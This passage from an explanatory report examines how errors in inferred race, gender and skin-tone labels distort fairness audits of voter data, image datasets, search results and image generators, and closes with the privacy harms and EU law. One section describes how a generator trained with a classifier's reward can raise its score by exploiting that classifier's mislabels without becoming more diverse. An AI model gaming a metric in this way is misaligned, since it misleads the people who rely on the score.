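Claude Haiku has the highest accuracy on the voters it labelled but the lowest share of correct labels across all voters, because it labelled only half of them. It refused to label 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. The voters it labelled were easy to classify. Pyethnicity labelled 90.0% of the same people correctly, and its accuracy rose to 94.1% when the researchers kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence.

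Haiku left 75% of the Black voters unlabelled, but only 18% of the Hispanic voters. Its labels would put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share is 25%. The share of voters it labelled also depended on the prompt. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, reduced that share to 31%. In a trial with 200 names, one wording led it to label only 1% of them.

The figures also depend on the sample's unusual mix of groups. The tool that uses only surnames would be about 80% accurate, up from 63.5%, if the groups were weighted to their shares of the US population. It labels most Black voters white, but in a mostly white population this lowers overall accuracy only a little.

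#### The gap in party registration

In this sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Black voters were also 4.3 years younger on average. The table shows what an auditor would have reported for both gaps without knowing anyone's race.

| Method | Registration gap (points) | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 | 4.3 |
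| Hard labels, Claude Haiku | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Hard labels, BISG with tract | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Hard labels, pyethnicity | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Hard labels, Gemini | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Hard labels, Qwen | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| Weighting, BISG with tract | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighting, pyethnicity | 20.6 | 3.3 |
| BIRDiE, BISG with county | 54.1 | 4.9 |
| BIRDiE, BISG with tract | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE estimated the gap to within 3 points with all three sets of probabilities tested, including one based on surnames alone.

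Weighting by predicted probabilities estimates the size of groups much more accurately than the differences between them. Weighting by pyethnicity's probabilities gave the Black share of the sample to within 0.3 points but underestimated the registration gap by 61%, an error that checking the share alone would not have revealed.

Hard labels understated the gap in the voter data but overstated the gaps in the mortgage data. The mortgage labels came entirely from place, which was closely tied to loan approval. The voter labels drew much of their information from names, and they mostly mixed Black and white voters together, as in the face recognition example.

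#### Splitting the age error into wrong and missing labels

Haiku had the smallest error of any hard-label tool for party registration and the largest error of any method for age. It overstated the age gap by six years. Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's race, so they could split this error exactly into two parts:

error from missing labels = gap among the labelled voters, using self-reports − gap among all voters, using self-reports

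error from wrong labels = gap among the labelled voters, using the tool's labels − gap among the labelled voters, using self-reports

The table shows Haiku's results at each step.

| Voters and labels | Age gap (years) | Registration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All voters, self-reported race | 4.3 | 52.9 |
| Voters Haiku labelled, self-reported race | 8.7 | 48.7 |
| Voters Haiku labelled, Haiku's labels | 10.3 | 33.8 |

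Missing labels added 4.4 years to the age gap, and wrong labels added the other 1.6. Even if every label Haiku gave had been correct, the auditor would still have reported twice the true gap. For party registration, wrong labels caused most of the error.

The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Leaving them out made Black voters as a group look younger than they were. Haiku's outright refusals had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, because the Black voters it refused to classify were younger than average. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify. Their data can't confirm this.

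Missing labels are therefore a form of selection, since they change who is in the comparison. A confusion matrix can't correct this, because it shows how many Black voters are missing but not that the missing ones are older. Discarding low-confidence labels carries the same risk, as the mortgage data showed.

Filling in missing labels with another tool reduces only selection bias. When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity's label wherever Haiku gave none, the estimated age gap was 4.2 years, almost exactly right. But the estimated registration gap fell from 33.8 to 26.7 points, further from the truth, because pyethnicity mislabelled many of the added voters.

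Combining language models with BISG had a similar drawback. Treating each model's answer or refusal as further evidence about race raised label accuracy from 74% to between 78% and 79%, but the combined probabilities didn't improve BIRDiE's estimates, which now understated the registration gap by 3 to 5 points. The language model and BISG both use the surname, so combining them counts that evidence twice and makes the probabilities overconfident.

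### What BIRDiE needs

BIRDiE's good results depend on conditions that an auditor usually can't check. It needs race probabilities that are correct on average for the people in the data. National surname tables may not provide these for a narrower group, such as the scientists discussed earlier.

It also requires surnames to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption fails if a landlord turns away applicants because of their surnames. It also fails if a broad racial category combines groups that differ in both surnames and incomes. An Asian American called Gupta, for example, is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans with many other surnames. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer groups, such as Japanese or Irish, and checking whether the estimate changes.

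Pipal and colleagues tested part of the assumption. Among voters of the same race in the same county, they found no clear link between how common a surname is among Black people and the party or age of voters with that surname. The test was weak, though, because this frequency varies little within each race.

A racial group's party mix can also vary from place to place, but the simplest version of BIRDiE assumes that it is the same throughout the state. More flexible versions let the mix vary by county, but half the counties in the sample had fewer than 80 voters. With probabilities based on surnames alone, the flexible versions understated the registration gap by 9 and 12 points. When the probabilities also used census tracts, every version came within about 2 points. An auditor can compare several versions without knowing anyone's race. In this study, the estimates differed most where the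 errors were largest, so close agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes two ways to handle outcomes that depend on place. Analysts can use BIRDiE to estimate separate rates for each area while sharing information between areas. Or they can drop the address and use probabilities from surnames alone, which makes the estimate less precise.

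The method is also less dependable for age than for party. Letting the average age vary by county, with tract-based probabilities, lowered BIRDiE's estimate of the age gap from 3.8 to 1.8 years, less than half the true figure. Both sets of tests come from North Carolina, so they provide little evidence of how well BIRDiE would work for other outcomes or in states where surnames and neighbourhoods are less predictive of race.

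#### Gender, skin tone and photographs

Pipal and colleagues know of no validated method of this kind for gender or for names outside the United States. An auditor could try the same calculation with the probability that Genderize.io gives for each first name, but BIRDiE's assumption would fail for any outcome related to age, such as income or health. First names go in and out of fashion, so a woman's first name is related to her age, and these outcomes would then be related to the name even among women.

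BIRDiE is harder to apply to photographs because it needs a clue that reveals the group but has no other connection to the outcome, such as a surname when the outcome is party registration. In an audit of a face recognition system, the classifier and the system work from the same picture. Dim light affects skin tone labels and can also make a face harder to recognise, so an apparent difference between skin tone groups could be an effect of lighting. Neither the voter studies nor the mortgage study tested such a case.

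For photographs, the auditor can instead compare the system's results by group within a random hand-labelled sample that includes pictures the tool couldn't label. The sample may have to be large. If women make up a tenth of the data, a sample of 500 contains about 50 women, and the margin of error for the 10-point recognition gap is about 10 points either way. The auditor could find more women for the same money by picking extra pictures from those the tool labels "woman", but would need to give these pictures less weight in the final estimate.

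## What the errors do to audits of image datasets and image generators

Audits of image datasets and generators rely almost entirely on inferred labels. Their largest findings, such as that a generator draws hardly any Black people, usually hold despite the known label errors, but rankings of similar generators and findings of small improvements often don't. Some of the errors are also systematic. These can arise when an audit compares labels based on appearance with self-reported ones, uses one classifier on generators with different visual styles, or scores a generator with the same classifier used to train it.

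### Two hundred million figures in LAION-400M

The largest of these audits, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million figures. A detector had found 277 million, but the researchers discarded the 28% that were less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels for such small crops did not reliably match human labels. The published shares therefore leave out many people in crowds and backgrounds.

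To train a gender classifier, the researchers used three small vision-language models to label 3 million crops as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people of different genders) or "unclear". They kept 25,000 crops for each label, and the three models agreed on nearly all of these. They trained the classifier on 80% of these crops and tested it on 10%. It matched 97.2% of the labels in the test set, but only 95% on Phase, a dataset with human labels, and 90% on FACET. The researchers suggest that mistakes in FACET's labels may explain the lower figure there.

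#### Why agreed cases make a classifier look better

The choice of test cases is another likely reason for the drop. Suppose gender is clear in 80% of the crops and ambiguous in 20%, and each of the three models correctly labels 98% of the clear crops and 60% of the ambiguous ones. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 94% of the clear crops but on only 28% of the ambiguous ones (0.6³ + 0.4³). Ambiguous crops then make up 7% of the agreed cases instead of 20%. A classifier as accurate as one of these models would correctly label 95% of the agreed cases, but only 90% of all the crops.

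The three models also agree on the wrong answer for nearly a quarter of the ambiguous crops that remain. If a classifier learns to copy those mistakes, the test counts them as correct. Real models learn from similar web images, so they probably share more mistakes than this example assumes.

The selection for race was stricter. The researchers searched captions for words, such as country names, linked to seven groups, and kept only crops on which all three models agreed. The classifier therefore learned from people whose captions and looks both fitted a category. It matched 87.4% of the labels in a test on the same kind of people. People whose race observers might disagree about were unlikely to appear in the training or test data.

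Two people then labelled 648 crops, chosen to cover all the classifier's categories. For race, the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.638, compared with 0.654). But kappa doesn't show the direction of errors, so a classifier with a similar kappa can still distort a count. Two people's counts will be similar if their disagreements cancel out, whereas a classifier that regularly labels Latino faces white will overcount white faces and undercount Latino ones. White, Latino and Middle Eastern were among the categories that people and the classifier confused most.

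#### Which findings the errors could overturn

The audit reports that 42% of the figures are men and 35% are women. In the human check, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear". If those guesses are mostly "male", as they were for the vision-language models tested on faceless figures, they inflate the share of men. To account for the whole 7-point gap, they would have to make up a sixth of the "male" labels and none of the "female" labels. Men therefore probably do outnumber women, though the true gap may be smaller than 7 points.

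About 28% of the figures are labelled "White", roughly four times as many as are labelled "Black", and more than half have no race label. White people are clearly the largest labelled group, but the ratio is much less certain because the classifier labelled figures "unclear" more often than the annotators did. If people could assign a race to a tenth of the "unclear" figures, the labelled groups would gain a combined 5 percentage points. That could change the ratio considerably, since only about 7% of the figures are labelled "Black".

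The researchers also tried keeping only the race labels above a confidence cut-off. This raised the white share further, probably because the classifier gives higher confidence scores to white faces. Similarly, a strict cut-off removes most Black Americans when race is inferred from surnames. The researchers' conclusions stayed the same, so they kept all the labels.

The audit's most serious finding is that in images whose captions contain crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled South Asian was 13% higher.

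Label errors could produce such increases if they are more common in these images. Suppose that 3% of the people in both sets are Middle Eastern, and that the classifier correctly labels 80% of them and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else as Middle Eastern. The measured share is then 3.4%. For errors alone to raise it by 206%, the false-label rate would have to reach about 8% in the images with crime words. For a group of the same size, a rate of 1.5% would produce a 13% increase.

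The finding for Middle Eastern people is therefore hard to attribute to classifier error, but the one for South Asians could easily be an artefact of it. The human check didn't measure error rates separately for images with crime words in their captions, so it can't resolve this. A classifier trained on crops chosen by their captions may have learned to rely on headscarves or other clothing, which could be more common in news pictures. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the crime-captioned images would show how much this affects the findings.

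#### Does the dataset's bias carry over to models?

The researchers also compared the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. For each of about 2,300 social categories, such as "sailor", they measured how often the dataset's pictures showed women and how strongly a model associated the word with women. A straight-line fit relating the two measures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the pictures used to test the model, and about 64% for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

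The Stable Diffusion figure may be too high. The researchers labelled the generated images with one of the three models that had supplied the training labels for the dataset. If that model labels obscured people in work clothes "male", the same mistake can appear in both the dataset and the generated images and strengthen the correlation. The CLIP result is less vulnerable to this problem because its lowest figure, 57%, comes from a separate set of faces. Shared labels therefore can't explain the whole relationship.

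### Image search results

Human labels avoid some of these problems. For *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected real image searches from 643 US residents and removed those that named a particular person or group. They sampled 220 of the remaining searches and hired 683 crowdworkers to label the faces in the top 15 results on Google and Bing. At least two workers labelled each face. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for several labellers, which was 0.81 to 0.85 for gender and 0.79 to 0.83 for age, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for skin tone.

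The most common skin tone on both search engines was step 2 of the Monk scale, and about two-thirds of the images were at step 3 or lighter. The workers' own skin tones were mostly light too, and workers with darker skin tended to choose darker labels. Gleason and colleagues therefore reweighted the labels as if there had been equal numbers of workers at each step from 1 to 9.

| | Google, average step | Bing, average step | Difference |
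|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.20 |
| Reweighted labels | 3.55 | 3.41 | 0.14 |

Both averages moved by about 0.4 steps, which is small compared with the skew towards light skin but twice the difference between the search engines. The 95% interval for the original difference was 0.07 to 0.35. If the margin of error stayed the same after reweighting, the new interval would be about 0 to 0.28. The claim that both search engines mostly show light-skinned people still holds, but the claim that Bing's results are lighter than Google's is doubtful.

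Reweighting can't remove a bias that all workers share, such as the tendency to see Black people as darker than white people with the same skin tone. The study's benchmark for skin tone is also weak. No population figures existed for the Monk scale, so the researchers compared each category of search with the scale's midpoint, 5.5. A real population's average could be well above or below that. In a country with an average of 4, a representative set of pictures would look too light by this test.

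The finding on age is more secure. Between 81% and 87% of the images showed people who looked 40 or younger, while half of all Americans are older than about 39. Even if the workers had guessed five years too low for everyone, more than 80% of the images would show people aged 45 or younger. The images skew young partly because fashion and children were among the most common search subjects.

### Two commercial image generators

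In the audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each produced 1,600 pictures in early 2026. The four prompts, which included "a person" and "someone", specified no gender or race. DeepFace labelled the faces, and the paper reports no human check of those labels.

| Label | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
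| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |

The gender result for Gemini's pictures is evidence that DeepFace reliably recognizes women in them, even though it matched the reference gender for only 85.4% of photographs in the benchmark described earlier. DeepFace's measured share of women was 93.7%. This share is a weighted average of the hit rate (how often it labels women "woman") and the false-label rate (how often it labels men "woman"), so it can't be higher than both. If DeepFace is more likely to give that label to women than to men, its hit rate on these pictures must be at least 93.7%.

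The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's generator. For the prompt "someone", DeepFace labelled 72.5% of the generated faces as women, so the hit rate on those pictures was at least 72.5%. If the rate was no lower for the other prompts, women make up at most 29.4 / 72.5, or 41%, of all faces. Label errors could therefore change the size of the two gender skews, but they are unlikely to reverse either one.

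The figure of 96% white needs more caution. If DeepFace labelled half of all other faces "White", the true share would still be about 93%. It would fall to 64% only if DeepFace mislabelled nine out of ten of them this way. Such a high error rate would be surprising for Black or East Asian faces, but less so for Latino and Middle Eastern ones. The audit is good evidence that both generators rarely draw Black or East Asian people unless the prompt asks for them, but weaker evidence about how many of the other faces would look white to people.

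#### Correcting colour before measuring skin

Generated pictures often have warm or dramatic lighting, so the audit adjusted their colours before measuring skin tone. The software evened out the contrast in lightness, then averaged the result with the original picture. It treated the brightest background pixels as white and shifted all the colours to match. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and grouped the remaining face pixels by colour. Finally, it averaged the largest groups and found the nearest step on the Monk scale.

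Each of these corrections can also introduce errors. If the brightest part of the background is a cream-coloured wall, for example, the software will treat cream as white and make the skin look bluer than it should.

The skin tone and race results are hard to reconcile. Gemini's faces had an average Monk step between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, although DeepFace labelled 95.9% of them white. For the prompt "a person", the average was 5.14, close to the middle of the scale. Either the race labels include many people who don't look white, or the colour measurement assigns white people skin tones that are too dark, or both. Matching pixels to the nearest Monk swatch was already unreliable on real photographs.

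Make-up could account for part of the difference in measured skin tone between images from Gemini and those from OpenAI's generator. Gemini mostly generated women, while OpenAI's generator mostly generated men. The paper notes that the women often wore blush, which lies on skin that the software measures, and that women's skin measured darker than men's. Comparing only the women from each generator would remove some of this effect.

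### Comparing generated faces with the census

An audit needs a benchmark to show that a group is underrepresented. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys audits of image generators. Some of these audits use equal shares for every group as the benchmark, and others use population statistics. Most don't specify how far a generator may be from the benchmark before it fails. In one that does, 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. Such a margin has to allow for label errors, because a classifier that shifts a group's measured share by 3 points can move an occupation into or out of it.

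The audit *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, from November 2026, uses the US census. Three generators each drew 100 pictures for 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles". Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each face to one racial category. For each prompt, the audit then calculated the distance between the generator's shares and the census shares:

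distance = ½ Σ |generated share − census share|

The distance is the share of pictures that would have to change category to match the census. It averaged 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the pictures. Kappa was 0.786 between them and 0.715 on average between each of them and Gemini. Agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.463, and Gemini often labelled people Hispanic when the researchers had labelled them white. The table uses invented shares to show the effect this error could have if Gemini labelled 10% of white faces Hispanic.

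| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Distance from census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | |
| Generator A, human labels | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Generator A, Gemini's labels | 54% | 20% | 21% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Generator B, human labels | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Generator B, Gemini's labels | 76.5% | 5% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.165 |

The error makes the accurate generator look worse and the one that generates too many white people look better. Imagen overrepresented white people more than the other two did, so Gemini's errors may have improved Imagen's score. The difference of 0.002 between Imagen and Flux Schnell is far too small to rank them. Stable Diffusion's last place is more certain, since its average distance is 0.14 larger.

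Labelling errors are even less likely to explain the shortage of Black people in Imagen's pictures. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 faces Black, or 1.1%, even though the researchers had deliberately included names, places and jobs with large shares of Black people. If 10% of the faces looked Black to people, Gemini would have had to miss almost nine out of ten of them.

#### Looks and self-reports measure different things

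Even perfect labels of perceived race wouldn't make the comparison with the census fair, because census figures record how people identify themselves. According to the surname table described earlier, 94.1% of Americans called Rodriguez are Hispanic. Suppose a generator returned photographs of a random sample of them. If observers recognised two-thirds of the Hispanic people as Hispanic and took the rest for white, the perceived Hispanic share would be 63%. The distance from the census would be 0.31, about the same as the best average in the audit, even though the pictures would represent the population accurately.

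The audit acknowledges that Hispanic people can have any appearance, and it doesn't recommend matching the census as a goal. A fairer benchmark would be photographs of real people from the same population, labelled in the same way as the generated faces. In the Rodriguez example, the target would then be 63% rather than 94.1%. Such photographs are expensive to collect, and few datasets also include people's self-reports.

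In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) rewrote prompts so that an image generator would draw demographic groups in chosen proportions, then measured the skin tones in the images. They warn that meeting a race target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones.

In the main test, the prompts gave equal weight to each demographic group, while the score measured how far the images were from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. The average deviation fell from 0.129 to 0.030, a large drop that shows the prompts changed the images. The remaining 0.030 is hard to interpret, because a generator that drew every group in equal numbers might still not produce equal thirds of skin tone.

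### Generators with different styles

A classifier's error rates can depend on the style of the pictures. With the error rates that Teo and colleagues measured, the same classifier would estimate different shares of women for two generators that produced equal shares, even though both made similar celebrity-like faces. The difference could be larger if one generator made bright studio portraits and the other made portraits with deep shadows.

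Skin measurements are especially sensitive to picture style. The November audit measured the lightness of faces labelled Black and found an average L* of 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen. It concluded that Stable Diffusion produces darker and more varied skin. That may be true, but the differences of 17 to 19 units are smaller than the 23-unit difference between two cameras photographing the same eight people, so Stable Diffusion may simply render its pictures darker. The prompts asked for ID-style portraits with clean backgrounds, which should have limited differences in style. If Gemini also relies on darkness to recognise Black people, picture style would affect the race counts too.

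A different classifier can also give a different result for the same pictures. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) measured the gender balance of 3,200 pictures of people in various occupations generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The split was almost exactly even according to CLIP and a small vision-language model, but about 59 to 41 according to FairFace. FairFace skipped 4% of the pictures because its detector found no face, but that is too few to explain the difference.

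Using several classifiers can show whether a comparison depends on the choice of classifier. In all three classifiers' results, this version of Stable Diffusion produced a more even racial mix than another generator, FLUX.1-dev, though the size of the difference varied. The consistent ranking is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an error that all three share.

The best check is to hand-label a random sample of each generator's pictures, rather than one sample from all the pictures together. The November audit checked 300 pictures from three generators, or about 100 from each. If Gemini mislabelled 10% of one generator's faces, a sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a very high error rate, but not to compare two similar generators. Google makes both Imagen and Gemini. If the two models were trained on the same captioned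 pictures, Gemini's error rates on Imagen's faces may be unusual, and only labels from people could show this.

### Training a generator with the classifier that scores it

Label errors become harder to detect when a classifier helps train the generator. Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's outputs and gradually adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. If the score comes from a classifier, the generator can raise it by depicting a more varied group of people or by producing images whose incorrect labels raise the score.

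Onoda and colleagues used CLIP to train generators towards equal shares of five perceived races. They measured the result with a Fairness Score, which is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when every picture falls in one category. For *D* categories with shares *p*,

*F* = 1 − Σ |*p* − 1/*D*| / (2(1 − 1/*D*))

CLIP often mislabels white people as Latino, and training could reward a generator for producing this error. On 500 real photographs of white people, CLIP labelled 212 as Latino and 258 as white. A generator that drew only white people should have a Fairness Score of 0, but if CLIP made the same errors on the generator's pictures, the score would be about 0.33. If CLIP labelled every face white at first, training could raise the score from 0 to 0.25 by changing a fifth of the faces so that CLIP labelled them Latino, even if people saw no difference.

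The researchers checked for this by also scoring the pictures with FairFace and the small vision-language model, neither of which they had used in training. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Version of the generator | CLIP (used in training) | Vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| Trained by scoring each picture on its own | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
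| Trained by counting the labels in a batch | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| New method | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

The new method rewards a set of pictures for its clearest example of each race, so different pictures count toward different groups. The improvement was large when measured with all three classifiers, equivalent to moving 19 to 29 of every 100 pictures from overrepresented groups to underrepresented ones. Errors of a few points can't explain a change of that size.

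Scoring each picture on its own raised the CLIP score by 0.027, equivalent to moving about 2 pictures in 100. The vision-language model's labels showed no improvement. FairFace's labels showed the same improvement as CLIP's, but the share of pictures in which its detector found no face had risen from 4% to 11%. The people missing from the count could easily account for the improvement in FairFace's labels.

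A test of set size shows how training can begin to exploit CLIP. As the sets grew from 5 to 13 pictures, the CLIP score rose from 0.664 to 0.703. The vision-language model's score fell from 0.642 to 0.629 and FairFace's from 0.773 to 0.759, changes small enough to be chance. A researcher who had only CLIP would have reported further progress and chosen the larger sets, but Onoda and colleagues chose sets of 5.

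Separate classifiers are a useful check, but they aren't fully independent, because models trained on similar web pictures can share stereotypes. The study had no human labels for the generated faces, and kappa between pairs of classifiers was only 0.37 to 0.45 on the original generator's pictures.

The researchers also recalculated the scores using only pictures on which all three classifiers agreed, and the new method still raised the score from 0.284 to 0.695. However, like the agreed cases in the LAION-400M audit, this test provides little evidence about the faces that are hardest to label. The three classifiers agreed on at least half of the faces that FairFace labelled white, Black or Asian, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino.

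The overall score can also rise while one group remains rare. According to FairFace, the new method reduced the white share from 57% to 27% but raised the Black share only from 3% to 8%, compared with an equal share of 20%.

The choice of classifier can change which method ranks first. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for candid photographs of people at work, the new method scored 0.555 with CLIP, slightly below the 0.563 for counting labels. With FairFace, the new method scored 0.667 and counting scored 0.585. The new method also ranked first with the vision-language model.

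## Harms, legal limits and alternatives to inference

More accurate labels would not settle whether anyone should infer gender, age or race. Supporters of inference argue that organisations can't fix discrimination they haven't measured, while critics argue that the labels misdescribe people and give governments or employers a new way to single them out. The risks depend heavily on whether someone uses the labels only to count people or also to make decisions about them.

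### The case for inference

A company with no data on its customers' race can't compare groups to find out whether it treats Black customers worse. Individual customers can't tell either, because each sees only their own refused loan or cancelled ride, which could have many explanations. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) therefore warns that deferring too strongly to privacy can hinder efforts against discrimination.

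Some of the best evidence that imperfect labels can help comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) used self-reported demographics from Uber users who agreed to share them for research. Every method of inferring race made significant errors, but the methods reliably matched the direction of the racial disparities found in the self-reports. This supports using inference to detect a gap, though not to measure its size. However, the evidence comes from one company's data, and label errors that are related to the outcome can create a gap where none exists.

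### The case against

Critics argue that a wrong label can be a harm in itself. Gautam and colleagues say that misgendering people damages their autonomy and dignity, and that the errors mostly affect already marginalised people. They don't accept that a fairness study justifies these harms. In an example from their own field, two researchers published a list of computational linguists with binary gender labels in 2012, and later studies reused it. The list misgenders some of these scientists and gives the former names of some who are transgender.

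Broad categories can also hide the people an audit is meant to help. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* gives the example of Hmong Americans, whose extreme disadvantage is not visible in data on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole. An audit that uses the category "Asian" could find no gap even if Hmong Americans fared worse. Official categories at least change over time, as KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* describes for the US census, while a classifier keeps applying the ones its developers chose.

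Storing the labels is also dangerous. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* notes that state agencies increasingly request and receive company data. It adds that removing names offers limited protection, because researchers have re-identified people in datasets with many demographic attributes. A list of inferred ethnicities could help a government find members of a group it persecutes.

Improving the technology can't resolve all of these objections at once. More accurate tools misdescribe fewer people, but they can also give persecutors more reliable lists of the minorities they target.

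### Publishing only totals

A common compromise is to infer labels but publish only totals. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, for example, infers gender and origin from authors' names to produce figures for whole research communities. The paper describes self-identification as more valid but infeasible at this scale.

Publishing only totals stops readers from looking up Robin's label, but the software usually still has to assign one to calculate those totals. To compare groups, it also has to link each person's label, or label probability, to their outcome. Publishing totals therefore gives strong protection against misuse only if the auditor deletes the individual labels afterwards, but then nobody can recheck them.

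Totals can also reveal individuals' labels. If a company reports 14 Black employees one month and 15 the next, and only one person joined in between, colleagues can work out that person's label. One solution is to withhold figures for small groups, as the consumer research system in *Advanced Consumer Behaviour Analysis* does. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count. In a common version, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With an ε of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 people, which is negligible for a count of 2,000 but more than a quarter of a group of five. Both methods lose the most information about small groups, which are often the ones an auditor is worried about.

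Publishing only totals does little to prevent people from being misdescribed. A tool with two gender categories counts no non-binary people, whether it publishes totals or individual labels. Still, a wrong total does less direct harm to any one person than a wrong decision about that person.

### Ranking people with inferred labels

Some developers also use inferred labels to make rankings of job or credit applicants fairer. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested how label errors affect these rankings. It used an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for recruiters' searches. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the whole list. If a group makes up a share *p* of the list, the top *k* places must include at least *p* × *k* of its members, rounded down. For example, if 40% of the applicants are women,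 the top ten must include at least four women. But the algorithm uses only the labels, so a man labelled "woman" can count as one of those four women.

In simulations with invented people and random scores, the rankings became less fair as the labels became less accurate. In some cases the original ranking was fairer than the corrected one.

The researchers then used three real lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 US startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The reference labels were each person's stated gender, with only two options, and their race as judged by three crowdworkers from a photograph. The researchers reran the algorithm with labels inferred from names or faces and compared the results with rankings based on the reference labels.

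It measured both how many members of each group appeared near the top and how much attention they would get. For attention, it assumed that the first position receives 1.5% of the total and each later position 1.5% less than the one above it:

attention at position *k* = 1.5% × 0.985ᵏ⁻¹

Position 50 then gets less than half as much attention as position 1, so small changes in rank can matter.

For chess players, every set of inferred labels produced a much less fair ranking than the reference labels did, and one set made the ranking less fair than the original. The equestrian rankings came closer to the fair version overall, but Hispanic men, whom the original ranking had not disadvantaged, were disadvantaged after the correction. Among the founders, one tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men as Asian or white. The algorithm then moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions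 to make up for the apparent shortage of Black men.

The average quality of the top candidates hardly changed in any of these tests, so a company that monitored only quality would not have noticed the problem. Some groups were very small (the equestrian list had only seven Asian men), so a group's results might differ on another list. The study also tested only one ranking algorithm, with tools from 2021 or earlier. But any algorithm that fills places by label will give some to the wrong people if the labels are wrong.

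#### Why a correct count can still produce an unfair ranking

Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are women, and a tool labels four of the women "man" and four of the men "woman". The tool still counts 40 women, which is correct. But if an algorithm then moves everyone labelled "woman" up the list, it promotes four men and passes over four women. Opposite errors cancel in a count, and a hand-labelled sample can correct much of the remaining error, but each error in a ranking affects a particular person.

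A ranking algorithm can account for uncertain labels, but its rankings are then fair only on average. Ghosh and colleagues think this might be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. An applicant who loses a job because of a wrong label is not helped if other rankings are fair.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred demographics in fair ranking algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate. They suggest collecting the data openly instead, and choosing self-reported or perceived labels to suit the purpose. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived labels to detect discrimination by hosts against guests. The researchers also suggest that developers consider whether an algorithm should rank people who don't want to share the data at all.

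### What EU law allows

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data, such as their faces, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The list does not include gender, age or skin tone, but a system that used skin tone to infer race could fall under the ban.

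The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. The auditor with 10,000 photographs wants to do this kind of labelling. Recital 30 of the Act gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is much less sensitive than labelling race. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exception also covers labelling that helps a dataset represent demographic groups equally. But the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out, and it is often unclear whether someone who copied photographs from the web acquired them lawfully.

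Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. One is that the system uses biometric data. A written name is not biometric data, so inferring traits from names falls outside the ban. Another condition is that the system categorises individuals, so labelling invented faces from an image generator should also fall outside the ban.

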